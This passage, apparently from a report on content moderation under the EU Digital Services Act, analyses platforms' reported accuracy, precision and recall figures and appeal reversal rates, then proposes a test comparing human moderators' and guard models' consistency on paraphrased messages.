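| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3% to 11% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 63% to 86% |
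| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

YouTube's accuracy for users' content was 98.9%, the same as a system that removed nothing would have scored. By YouTube's figures, its system caught 15 of every 10,000 violations. TikTok's accuracy is lower, but it can't be compared with YouTube's because TikTok's figures imply that nearly everything in its collection broke the rules. Snapchat's accuracy, precision and recall can't all describe the same decisions, because precision of 94% and recall of 95% would require an accuracy of at least about 89%. The three figures may be averages over different systems, which would also make the prevalence of violations implied by other platforms' figures less reliable.

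Some platforms may also define the measures differently. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, before the template applied. The rate fell to 91.8% in six months, probably because the calculation changed rather than because the system got worse. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, the same number that appears as recall in the template. If TikTok counted only the violations it found, its recall figure excludes everything that both its systems and its moderators missed.

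Even with good precision, a platform as large as TikTok makes many moderation mistakes. Shopifreaks (2026) reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically. If 97.6% of those automatic removals were correct, as in the previous half-year, about 2.3 million were wrong.

Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages. Trujillo and colleagues also found large discrepancies between the reports and the EU's database of individual decisions. YouTube reported that it had acted against users' content about 30 million times on its own initiative and under its own rules, but the database held only about 170,000 of these measures. Platforms and officials were still discussing data quality in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital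 Services Act*.

Appeals come closer to testing consistency, because someone reviews the same decision again. The European Commission says platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through their internal systems. Independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. But users choose which decisions to appeal, and a reviewer may have new information, so neither figure is an error rate for moderation as a whole. Appeals also rarely show whether the platform left up an equivalent post by someone else.

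### No published target for guard models

No guard developer appears to publish a consistency target, such as a maximum flip rate on clearly harmful messages. Pinneri and Louizos wrote in November 2025 that developers had not treated consistency under rewording as a main goal of training. They don't propose an acceptable flip rate either.

A target would be easier to justify if people and guards had taken the same test. That test would need clearly harmful, borderline and clearly harmless messages, each with at least one paraphrase. A panel of people would first judge whether each paraphrase says the same thing as its original and is equally harmful under the rule. An automatic filter is a poor substitute for this panel. When Pinneri and Louizos made their filter very strict, 92% of the sentence pairs it accepted were very similar, but it found only 6.5% of all the very similar pairs.

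Another group would judge the originals, and the messages that split them nearly evenly would count as borderline. The moderators in the test would then judge each original and, some weeks later, either a paraphrase or the unchanged text. The guard would judge the same pairs. If the guard gets ten paraphrases of a message, each moderator should also get ten, or the researchers should compare one paraphrase at a time for both.

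The test would be practical for harmful messages, because about 400 pairs are enough to measure a flip rate near 50% to within five percentage points. Changes on harmless messages are rarer, and measuring a rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 points takes about 19,000 pairs. A guard can judge that many in minutes, but it would be a lot of work for moderators. A smaller test could still set an upper limit for moderators. If they changed none of their verdicts on 600 harmless pairs, their true rate would probably be below 0.5%. These numbers assume independent judgments, so the test would need more pairs if each moderator judged many of them.

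The researchers would report separate rates for changes from "harmful" to "harmless" and from "harmless" to "harmful". They would do this for clear and borderline messages separately, and for people and the guard separately. A platform could then multiply each rate by the number of such messages it receives to estimate how many harmful messages it would let through and how many harmless ones it would block.
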